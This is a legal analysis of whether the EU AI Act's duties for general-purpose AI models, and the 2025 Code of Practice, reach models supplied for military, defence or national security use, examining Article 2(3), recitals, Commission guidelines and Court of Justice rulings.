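# Military-Relevant Capabilities under the EU's General-Purpose AI Rules and Code of Practice

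## The EU rules for general-purpose models and the military exclusion

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern finished products such as hiring tools, medical devices and chatbots, but Chapter V places duties on the developers of the large models on which companies build such products. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes from the Act.

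The military exclusion covers AI systems, but the Chapter V duties apply to models, and the same model can run a bank's customer chat and a defence ministry's planning software. It is therefore debatable whether the developer's duties still apply when the customer is an army. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance, creates a further problem. It names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, and none of them is help with conventional weapons such as explosives, missiles or armed drones.

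### Models and systems

Suppose a defence ministry buys a tool to search and summarise its documents. A software company built the tool, including its login page, search index, file permissions and query box. To write the summaries, the tool sends text to another company's large language model. Under the Act, the tool is an AI system and the language model is an AI model. The software company is the provider of the system, the other company is the provider of the model, and the ministry is a "deployer", a body that uses a system under its own authority.

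The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, makes the same distinction in its published answers to questions about the Act. It relies on recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act. Under that recital, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone, through its AI Office, enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models. A model provider comes under the Act when it places its model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act applies wherever the provider is based. A public body can also be a provider, so a ministry that developed a general-purpose model and put it on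 the market under its own name would face the same duties as a company.

### Which models carry duties

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission provided one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data.

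The criterion is only indicative. A small model still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable, and a model can pass the compute test without being general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. It does not qualify because it does one narrow job, and models for chess or weather also fall outside the definition. By the same reasoning, a network trained only to pick out vehicles in drone footage is probably not a general-purpose model, and its developer would owe no Chapter V duties even if the Act had no military exclusion, so the hard cases are broad language models.

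A smaller class of general-purpose models is classified as having systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it. The list of protected interests includes public security but not defence, though a weapon can harm listed interests such as safety or society as a whole.

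No one can directly observe whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", so Article 51(2) presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general criterion, unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate compute in advance, a provider may learn this before training begins.

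Providers can contest the classification, but they carry the burden of proof, and their duties continue while the European Commission considers their arguments. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission holds that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to contain. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The class has no fixed minimum level of capability, because what counts as "most advanced" changes as the field progresses.

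In its Guidelines, the Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities) through all later development by the provider or on the provider's behalf, before or after release. On this approach, a variant that the developer itself trains further for a defence customer would still be the same model. Different rules apply when someone else modifies the model.

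The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so they carry considerable weight in practice.

### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model, such as the maker of the ministry's document tool, the information they need to understand it. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties on certain conditions, unless the model carries systemic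 risk.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods;
- assess and mitigate its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure against cyberattack.

The Commission expects work on risks to continue throughout the model's life, with more thorough rounds at regular intervals and before key decisions. Incident reporting is the duty that fits military use least well. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The model provider's duty therefore depends on events in products that other people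 run. If the product is a targeting aid, a death may be the intended result, and the definition includes no guidance on how to treat such deaths.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 set out duties but give little detail on how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to supply that detail, and the Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

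A company that signs this last chapter makes ten commitments, listed in the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition of the Code hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The company writes a framework for managing systemic risk. It identifies the risks a model poses, analyses each one using model evaluations and other methods, and decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead with the model. It puts safety and security measures in place and sends the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market. The remaining commitments cover internal responsibilities, serious incidents and documentation. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

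A provider signs the Code by emailing a form to the Commission. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe, and lesser-known firms such as Pleias and Domyn. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list was slightly longer at first, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta declined to sign. The signatories have a joint task force under the AI Office, which first met at the end of January 2026, according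 to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

Signing the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the Act but does not prove it. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the Member States sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In its call for signatures, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. However, one of the Code's objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, likewise attributes "limited legal effect" to such codes in recital 41 and denies them a presumption of conformity. If Article 55 covers a risk that the Code does not name, a provider that follows the Code to the letter may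 therefore still fall short of the Act's requirements.

### Article 2(3), sentence by sentence

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as of 30 July 2026, contains the current wording of the military exclusion, which has three sentences of rather different scope.

The opening sentence concerns the division of powers between the EU and its Member States. The Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law", and it does not affect the Member States' competences concerning national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with related tasks. A private contractor working for an intelligence service can therefore benefit as much as the service itself. The sentence refers to fields of activity and does not mention systems or models.

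The next sentence is what people usually mean by "the military exclusion". It takes AI systems out of the Act "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Again, the purpose matters and the type of entity does not, so a private firm can qualify, and a defence ministry does not qualify merely by being one. Because of the words "in so far", the same product can be outside the Act for some uses and inside it for others.

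The closing sentence excludes systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, but whose output is used there exclusively for the same purposes. Without it, the Act would apply to them under Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers in other countries when the output of their systems is used in the Union. An example would be an ally outside the EU that runs an image-analysis system on its own servers and sends the results to a military headquarters in a Member State.

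Both sentences on military purposes mention only AI systems. Two other exclusions in the same Article, for scientific research (Article 2(6)) and for research, testing and development before market release (Article 2(8)), refer to "AI systems or AI models". DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act*, a data-protection firm's copy of the text as published in 2024, has the same difference in wording, so it dates from the original law. In the example, the document tool is outside the Act if the ministry uses it exclusively for defence work, but the exclusion does not explicitly address the language model inside the tool.

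The military exemption in Article 2(3) does not depend on what an AI system was designed for. A summarising tool that a company designed for law firms, and that an army then uses only for defence planning, is outside the Act for that use. A general question-and-answer page from the European Commission can mislead on this point, because it describes the exemption as covering AI systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Where the page and the Act differ, the Act takes precedence.

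### Mixed purposes and later re-use

The legislators explained the exclusion in recital 24, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding. The legislators based the defence exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which protects the essential functions of the Member States, and on the special character of national and common EU defence policy. Defence is subject to public international law, which they considered the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. They excluded national security because it remains the sole responsibility of each Member State and has its own operational needs and national rules.

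The recital also covers cases that Article 2(3) leaves unclear, which the ministry's tool can illustrate. If the software company markets the tool to both armed forces and hospitals, the tool is within the Act and the company must make it comply, but the army's use of it for defence stays excluded. If the company sells the tool only for civilian work and the army uses it anyway, the military use is outside the Act, whether or not the tool is modified.

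A military system falls within the Act if it is re-used for other purposes, even temporarily, such as when an army lends a tool to the police or to a relief agency after a flood. Whoever uses it for the new purpose should then ensure that it complies, unless it already does. This could be an unwelcome surprise for the relief agency, which did not build the tool and may know little about it.

The Article requires that the purpose be *exclusively* military, defence or national security, while the first sentence of recital 24 omits "exclusively". The difference matters little, because the recital's passage on mixed purposes restores the idea and the Article would prevail in any case. More important for general-purpose models, recital 24 covers only AI systems. The legislators set out what happens when a system moves between military and civilian use, but not what happens when a model serves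 both at once.

### Dates, and what the 2026 reform changed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, including by demanding information and imposing fines. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, the Commission can therefore enforce the duties for newer models but not yet for these older ones, some of which ministries may already use.

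The EU's Digital Omnibus delayed parts of the AI Act, but not the duties of providers of general-purpose models. It moved the requirements for high-risk AI systems in sensitive fields such as employment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to start marking AI-generated content.

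The Omnibus leaves the military exclusion unchanged. In Article 2, it only replaces paragraphs 2 and 7, on regulated products and data protection, and adds a paragraph 13 on high-risk systems. It also makes no changes to Articles 51 to 55, which cover the classification of models and providers' duties. In Article 56, it removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a binding implementing act, leaving it to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

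The AI Office now has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. A model developer that sells its own chat assistant to a ministry would therefore answer to the AI Office for the model and also for the assistant, to the extent the Act covers the assistant. National authorities still supervise the document tool from the separate software company.

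## The view that the duties stay with the model whoever uses it

On a literal reading of Article 2(3), a defence ministry's document tool can fall outside the Act while the language model inside it remains covered. The model's developer would then owe the same duties whether it sells to banks, hospitals or armies. The argument for this reading starts from the words "AI systems", but much of its strength comes from the distinction between systems and models in the rest of the Act.

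### Systems in one exclusion, models in another

The research exclusions in Article 2(6) and 2(8) name models as well as systems, which shows that the legislators could mention models when they wanted to. The recitals in the adopted text that the Council of the EU published have the same contrast. Recital 24, on defence, mentions only AI systems, while recital 25, on research, mentions systems and models. Lawmakers who include something in one rule and leave it out of a neighbouring one probably meant to leave it out, an inference lawyers call an argument *a contrario*.

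The Act's open-source exemption is a better test of whether "AI systems" includes the models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or transparency rules. Like the military exclusion in Article 2(3), it does not mention models. If it covered them anyway, developers of open models would already be free of nearly every duty. Chapter V's much smaller exemption for open models, which leaves the copyright and training-summary duties in place, would then be largely pointless. It would be odd for "AI systems" to have a broader meaning in Article 2(3).

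The military exclusion also relies on concepts that the Act uses only for AI systems. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows this division from Article 1 onwards. The rules for AI systems cover their placing on the market, putting into service and use, whereas the rules for general-purpose models cover only their placing on the market. Article 3 defines "deployer" and "intended purpose" only for systems, and the Act has no equivalent terms for models. The test in Article 2(3) is the purpose for which someone supplies or uses a product, which is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the same model can summarise supply records and medical notes.

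*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that the duties arise when the provider places the model on the market, whether through a library, a download, a physical copy or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests to the model). Under Recital 97, the model rules continue to apply when the model is built into an AI system, and a developer that puts its own model into its own product has the model duties in addition to any duties for the product.

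The same recital contains an exception for a developer that uses its own model only internally, for processes that are not essential to anyone else's product or service and do not affect people's rights. But the legislators added that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accordingly excludes such models from the internal-use exception. The legislators thus kept the duties in place even for a powerful model that no outside customer uses. It would be strange if they had meant a sale to an army to remove those duties without mentioning it. However, recitals are not binding, and "always" concerns obligations "under this Regulation", which presupposes that the Act applies.

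### Why the customer does not change the risk

Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a defence contract does not reduce those capabilities. A model that can help an intruder break into a hospital's network can still do so after an army starts using it.

The procedure for disputing the classification follows the same logic. In its Guidelines, the European Commission advises providers to submit benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture, size, training techniques and expected use of tools, but it does not list information about the model's customers.

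Customers matter because the definition also mentions a model's "reach", and a model with one military customer reaches far fewer people than a popular chatbot. But the definition treats reach and foreseeable harm as alternatives, so a capable model with few users can still qualify. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which is easy to show for a model on general sale and harder for one that runs only on a ministry's closed network.

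The Court of Justice has also long interpreted security exceptions strictly, as Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. She argues that Article 2(3) already goes further than the Court's national security case law allows. A court that doubts the exclusion as it stands is unlikely to extend it to models, which the legislators did not name. This support is indirect, because the cases she cites concern Member States that invoked security against EU rules, and her post discusses only AI systems.

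### One model, two customers

Suppose a developer sells access to a model with systemic risk to a bank and a defence ministry. The bank uses it to build a customer chat assistant. A contractor uses it to build a planning tool that ministry staff use only for defence. The two AI systems now share one model. Model rules and system rules can apply to the same product, as the European Commission notes about AI agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as systems.

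The developer must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative there. These duties apply once for the model, however many customers the developer has, and the sale to the bank would be enough to trigger them.

The bank must make sure customers know that its assistant is a machine. If it also uses the assistant to decide who gets a loan, the heavier rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, including a requirement to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Article 2(3) removes any duties the Act would otherwise give the contractor and the ministry for the planning tool, but the developer keeps all of its own.

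Even on this reading, two of the developer's duties fit awkwardly in the ministry's case. According to recital 101, the information that the developer owes to companies building on the model helps them integrate it and meet their own legal obligations. The contractor has no obligations under the Act for the planning tool, so it needs the information only for integration. Incident reporting is a harder problem because it depends on failures in AI systems. If the planning tool malfunctions and someone dies, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report because the malfunction happened in a system outside the Act. The exclusion may therefore weaken this duty indirectly.

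Even if a court read "AI systems" in Article 2(3) as including models, the exclusion would still require an exclusively military purpose, and a model that is also on sale to banks does not have one. If the court treated models as recital 24 treats mixed-purpose systems, the developer would keep all its duties. Whether Article 2(3) covers models therefore matters mainly for a model, or perhaps a version of a model, that a developer supplies only to armed forces. In that case, it also matters whether the supply counts as placing the model on the market.

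### How the exclusion and the model chapter came apart

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier.

At that point, all the relevant provisions concerned systems. The European Commission's *Council of EU*, a summary of the position, describes an explicit exclusion for national security, defence and military purposes, and rules for "general purpose AI systems" under which a later implementing act would have specified how some high-risk requirements applied to them. The research exclusion also covered AI systems and their outputs, according to *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*,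 a report by the European criminal law journal eucrim, so the contrast between the research and military exclusions did not yet exist.

The French law professor Marion Ho-Dac (2024) wrote in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that negotiators added the category of general-purpose models at the end of the talks, under pressure from the rapid public spread of generative AI. She attributes the strength of the military exclusion to the Council, which wanted to preserve the Member States' powers over security and the EU's strategic autonomy. The governments had therefore secured the main lines of the exclusion before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models.

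At some point after December 2022, negotiators added models to the research exclusion but not to the military one. An undated draft with pre-final numbering, reproduced in *Article 2* by the software company Algolia, already extends the research exclusion to "AI systems and models". Vogiatzoglou dates the detailed wording of Article 2(3) to the final stages of the talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, around the time the model rules took shape. This makes it less likely that negotiators simply overlooked models in the military exclusion, though the recitals give no reason for the difference.

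In 2026, legislators amended the Act through the European Union's Digital Omnibus. Recital 9 explains that they extended a permission to process sensitive data, for detecting and correcting bias, to providers of AI models as well as systems. They did not similarly extend the military exclusion to models, which makes its original omission slightly less likely to be a mistake. But the Omnibus was meant to simplify the Act, and legislators had little reason to reopen a sensitive compromise on defence.

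### Who holds this view, and where it is weakest

This view is mostly an inference from the text, and it is hard to name anyone who has defended it in public. The nearest statement is in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a paper on the geopolitics of AI risk, which treats the Act's obligations as binding for dual-use technologies and treats only exclusively military systems as unregulated. The paper mentions this only in passing and does not distinguish models from systems.

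Others came close to making this point. Ho-Dac says that the research exclusion covers models, restates the military exclusion without mentioning them, and does not comment on the difference. She notes that the Act can still affect defence, but her example is mixed-use systems, such as those in drones. Hermanns and colleagues also list the exclusions without comment, although they discuss the difference between models and systems at some length.

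Campaigners have concentrated on systems too. Verfassungsblog reports that critics of the national security exclusion include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Disability Forum, and that there are fears governments will use the exclusion to deploy intrusive systems, for example at borders. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius worries about dual-use systems, which he thinks the Act does not explicitly address. The Commission, which would have to enforce the duties, did not include a separate section on military use in the Guidelines.

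The argument is weakest where it infers intention from omission, because Article 2 is not drafted carefully enough to support that inference. Article 2(6) excludes AI models "put into service" for research, yet under Article 3 only a system can be put into service. Someone probably added "or AI models" to an older sentence without adjusting the rest. Negotiators who worked that hastily on one paragraph could also have overlooked another. Hermanns and colleagues also note that the legislators never defined "AI model", which makes the boundary between models and systems controversial.

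The comparison with open-source models depends less on what the negotiators had in mind, and a court would still have to add a word to the military exclusion to extend it. But these textual points all concern the sentences on military purposes. The opening sentence of Article 2(3) protects the Member States' competences in national security and does not mention systems. A government could accept the whole argument about "AI systems" and still object that EU duties on a model built for its intelligence service interfere with those competences.

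## The view that defence use takes a model outside the Act

A government that objects to EU duties on its suppliers can rely on the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which excludes areas outside Union law from the Act and protects national security competences, without resolving the dispute about the words "AI systems". If a duty on a model's developer interferes with those competences, this argument applies even though a model is not a system.

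### The argument from the Treaty

The sentence restates a limit in the Treaty on European Union, which ranks above any regulation. Article 4(2) requires the Union to respect the essential functions of the State, including territorial integrity, law and order and national security, and it makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each Member State. On this view, the legislators could not have brought a national security model under Chapter V, so the fact that they left models out of the military exclusion is not evidence that Chapter V applies to such a model.

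Suppose an intelligence service pays a company to train a large model that finds weaknesses in foreign computer networks. If Chapter V applied and the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to notify the Commission, revealing that the model exists. It would also have to give the AI Office documentation on request, test the model for cyber offence and mitigate the risk, although cyber offence is what the service is paying for. A government could reasonably say that this affects how it protects national security, and that the company's private status is irrelevant because the Act's sentence on national security applies whatever type of entity the state entrusts with the task.

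Armies can make much the same argument. The opening sentence mentions national security and not defence, but the Court of Justice counts the principal tasks of the armed forces among the essential functions that the Union must respect. The legislators gave a further reason in recital 24, where they called public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. That reason does not depend on the distinction between models and systems. If international law should govern a targeting aid, it would be odd for EU product law to govern the language model it mainly relies on.

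Some researchers treat defence as a separate field. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out all defence and national security instruments, regardless of the role general-purpose AI plays in them, because a separate and often unpublished body of rules governs these fields. That choice only sets the survey's scope, though, and the survey describes the EU's defence exclusion as applying to AI systems.

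The appeal to international law is the weaker half of the argument. International law mainly binds states, and it does not require a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI would not fill this gap because it also has an exception for national security, as Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog. Defence as a whole is not outside Union law either, since the EU has a common defence policy and funds military research through the European Defence Fund.

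### Telecom companies and the intelligence agencies

Member States have already tried the argument from Article 4(2) in court. On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice ruled on laws in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium that required telecom companies to store users' traffic and location data or pass it to the authorities. Such data shows who contacted whom, when and from where. Several governments argued that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications did not apply because the laws served national security. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), the judges rejected this argument and held that a law requiring companies to keep data, or to forward it to intelligence agencies, falls within the directive even if its purpose is national security.

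In *Privacy International*, the British case, the Court held that a state may not make companies hand over data indiscriminately to the security agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, which dealt with the French and Belgian rules, it also ruled out indiscriminate storage as a routine precaution, but allowed a state to order such storage when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. EU law still applied to these measures, though it gave states more room on national security grounds.

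Vogiatzoglou takes the French ruling to mean that an activity falls outside EU law on national security grounds only when the state carries it out without private companies. By that standard, a ministry that trained and ran its own model would be outside EU law, but a company that sold the ministry a model would still be subject to it.

The comparison with telecom companies is imperfect in ways that help the governments. In the 2020 cases, states had imposed the duties and EU law protected the companies' customers, whereas under Chapter V the EU imposes the duties and the state wants its supplier to be free of them. The privacy directive also lists national security among the grounds on which states may restrict the rights it grants, so its drafters plainly expected it to cover some security laws. The AI Act has no such clause for models, and it says that it leaves national security competences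 untouched.

The Member States chose this approach deliberately. Vogiatzoglou traces the Act's exception to 2021, when they responded to the Court by seeking a national security exception for both public and private actors in a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. Nearly the same wording then went into the AI Act. In her view, the Court's case law is part of EU primary law and overrides the exception where the two conflict.

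That conclusion probably goes too far. The Court decided that Article 4(2) does not by itself exempt private companies from EU law. It did not decide that legislators must regulate everything the Treaty allows them to. The governments can therefore no longer argue that the Treaty forbids all Chapter V duties on a private developer, but they can still argue that the legislators chose to exempt some developers. That argument depends largely on the meaning of "entrusted" in Article 2(3). An intelligence service probably entrusts a developer with a national security task when it commissions a model for its own operations, but an army does not do so merely by buying the same access that the developer sells to everyone.

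### A soldier's overtime

The Court dealt more directly with the armed forces in *B.K. v Slovenia*, decided on 15 July 2021. B.K. was a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army who spent seven days a month on uninterrupted guard duty. For each of those days, the defence ministry paid him his ordinary salary for eight hours and 20% of his basic salary for the remaining hours, when he had to stay at the barracks and be available. He claimed overtime for those remaining hours instead, at a rate of 130% according to slides on the case from EUROMIL (2022), a European association of soldiers' organisations.

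Slovenia's supreme court asked whether the EU's working time directive applied to soldiers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 131/21* (2021), the judges found that Article 4(2) does not remove soldiers' working hours from EU law. But the EU rules must not hinder the armed forces in performing their essential functions, and they must take account of the threats and conflicts that each state faces. Each state still makes the basic choices about its forces, such as whether to have conscription.

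The Court then listed the military activities to which the directive does not apply, set out in FRA's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021), a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency. They are:

- initial or operational training and actual military operations;
- work so particular that a rota is unsuitable;
- responses to exceptional events that endanger the community at large;
- activities in which applying the directive would inevitably harm actual operations.

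The directive normally covers administration, repairs and health services, unless soldiers provide them as part of an operation. The Court left it to the Slovenian judges to decide whether the directive covered B.K.'s guard duty.

If a court reasoned in the same way about models, it would look at the effect of each duty separately. Requiring a developer to have a copyright policy or publish a summary of the training data for a model on general sale does not harm military operations. A duty to give the AI Office details of classified training data could, as could a duty to make a model refuse requests that a military cyber unit needs to make during an operation. The government would have to explain the harm in each case, and its position would be weaker than Slovenia's in one respect, because Slovenia was defending its conduct towards its own soldiers, whereas Chapter V regulates a supplier.

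The four exceptions would not apply directly to the AI Act, however. The Court based them partly on a clause in EU workplace safety law that exempts public service activities whose special features inevitably conflict with that law's rules. The opening sentence of Article 2(3) does not require such a conflict. It requires only that the Act should not "affect" national security competences, and a government could argue that even a modest disclosure duty affects them.

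### National security and public security

Article 2(3) covers national security but not public security, and the two are hard to separate. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as a country's overriding interest in protecting the core functions of its state and the fundamental interests of its society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. EU law describes public security in similar terms, as protection against serious threats to a fundamental interest of society, including threats to public institutions, essential services and military interests.

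The Court distinguishes national security from public security by the seriousness and circumstances of the threat. A threat to national security is severe and present or foreseeable. Public security also covers the general and permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime. In the 2020 cases, a serious threat to national security could justify an order to store everyone's traffic and location data, but for serious crime and threats to public security the Court allowed only targeted storage.

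The AI Act has a similar boundary. It covers AI systems for law enforcement, which Article 3(46) defines to include preventing threats to public security. A police force that uses an AI tool against burglars is therefore subject to the Act. A force that uses the tool to investigate a terrorist offence is normally subject to it too, but an intelligence service that uses the same tool to watch for an imminent attack is not.

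Gendarmeries such as the French Gendarmerie nationale and the Italian Carabinieri are a hard case because they have military status but do a great deal of ordinary police work. In *B.K.*, the Court treated military services for public order and prosecution, like repairs and administration, as work that EU rules can normally cover. Military status alone therefore does not take a gendarmerie's use of AI outside the Act. The Act applies when officers use a document tool to investigate thefts, but not when a unit uses the same tool on a military operation. A company that sells the gendarmerie one tool for both purposes must make it comply with the Act.

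Intelligence services work mainly on national security, but some also investigate crimes or help the police to do so, and the Act applies to that work. Vogiatzoglou points out that these agencies increasingly work with the police, and that a developer cannot know in advance whether a threat will be present and severe or merely general. The developer of the underlying model knows even less than the company that built a tool on it, because it may not be able to tell which unit is sending requests or why. To rely on an exclusively national security purpose, a developer would have to restrict the customer's use in the contract and depend on the customer to comply.

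### How the Commission reads "exclusively"

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) gives the European Commission's most detailed account of Article 2(3). The Commission published these guidelines in February 2025 to explain the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring. They are separate from its July 2025 Guidelines on general-purpose models.

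Like the Act, the Commission looks at a system's purpose. Its main examples concern remote biometric identification, recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A company that offers such a system for both law enforcement and national security must make it comply with the Act. A private operator that uses one to gather intelligence for a national intelligence agency is outside the Act. Anyone who wants to use a military system for civilian or police work must first check that it complies.

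The Act applies to Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The Commission does not explain why, but it is probably because Article 4(2) reserves national security to the Member States, so an EU agency has no national security powers to protect.

The Commission also quotes the Court's statement in *Privacy International* that a national measure to protect national security cannot make EU law inapplicable. This matters for models because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it has already adopted the case law least helpful to the governments. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the criminal law journal eucrim, says that the Commission wants the exclusions to be read narrowly. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the question of models, because they are not binding, they concern practices that the Act bans only for AI systems, and their section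 on military purposes does not mention models.

The Commission's general question-and-answer page exempts systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes. If a court applied that wording to models, hardly any general-purpose model could qualify for the exemption, because such models are by definition capable of many different tasks. Under the Act's own wording, which is much less strict, a broadly capable model could still qualify if its developer supplied it exclusively for defence. The page also exempts research on an "AI system or model" before release but mentions only systems in the military exemption. This may mean that the Commission sees the two exemptions differently, but the evidence is slight because the page is a short summary for the general public.

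### What governments and industry have wanted

The Member States argued for a broad exclusion from early in the negotiations. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) found that a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council did not make clear whether the exclusion covered systems that private companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armed forces, or military work that does not involve lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The exclusion in the final Act covers both. It applies to systems that anyone places on the market exclusively for military purposes, and in recital 24 the legislators mention military and defence activities beyond the use of lethal force.

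Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the exemptions in the Council's 2022 position were there because a number of Member States wanted them. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, based on internal documents from the negotiations, describes how France and other states secretly lobbied for national security exemptions and other loopholes. Much of what they sought would have given more freedom to police and border authorities, whose work is mostly public security.

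This lobbying shows that governments wanted control over their security work, including work they hand to private companies. It is much weaker evidence of what they wanted for general-purpose models, because the reported disputes were about surveillance and the exclusion of systems. A government that wanted to exempt a model would have to argue from the purpose of the opening sentence, with little support from the negotiating history.

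Defence companies' arguments are harder to document, but the commercial problem is clear enough. Vogiatzoglou says that a developer serving both public security and national security customers would need at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. She doubts that a separate national security system would be profitable. She also cites an argument that useful AI usually begins with commercial providers and reaches the armed forces later. A broad exemption would spare such companies some paperwork, and it fits the political mood. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, has said the EU is "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China.

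For model developers, though, the cost of separate products is a weak reason to exempt a model already on sale, because selling it to an army does not add a second set of Chapter V duties. Conflict arises instead when the army wants a model with fewer safeguards than the developer's other customers get.

### Models made for the state and models on general sale

The view is most convincing for a model that a ministry or intelligence service develops for itself, or commissions from a contractor for its sole use. The model's purpose is then exclusively national security or defence, and any contractor is carrying out a task entrusted to it by the state. Notifying the Commission could reveal a capability that the state wants to keep secret. Such a model may fall outside Chapter V anyway, if supplying it to the state does not count as placing it on the market.

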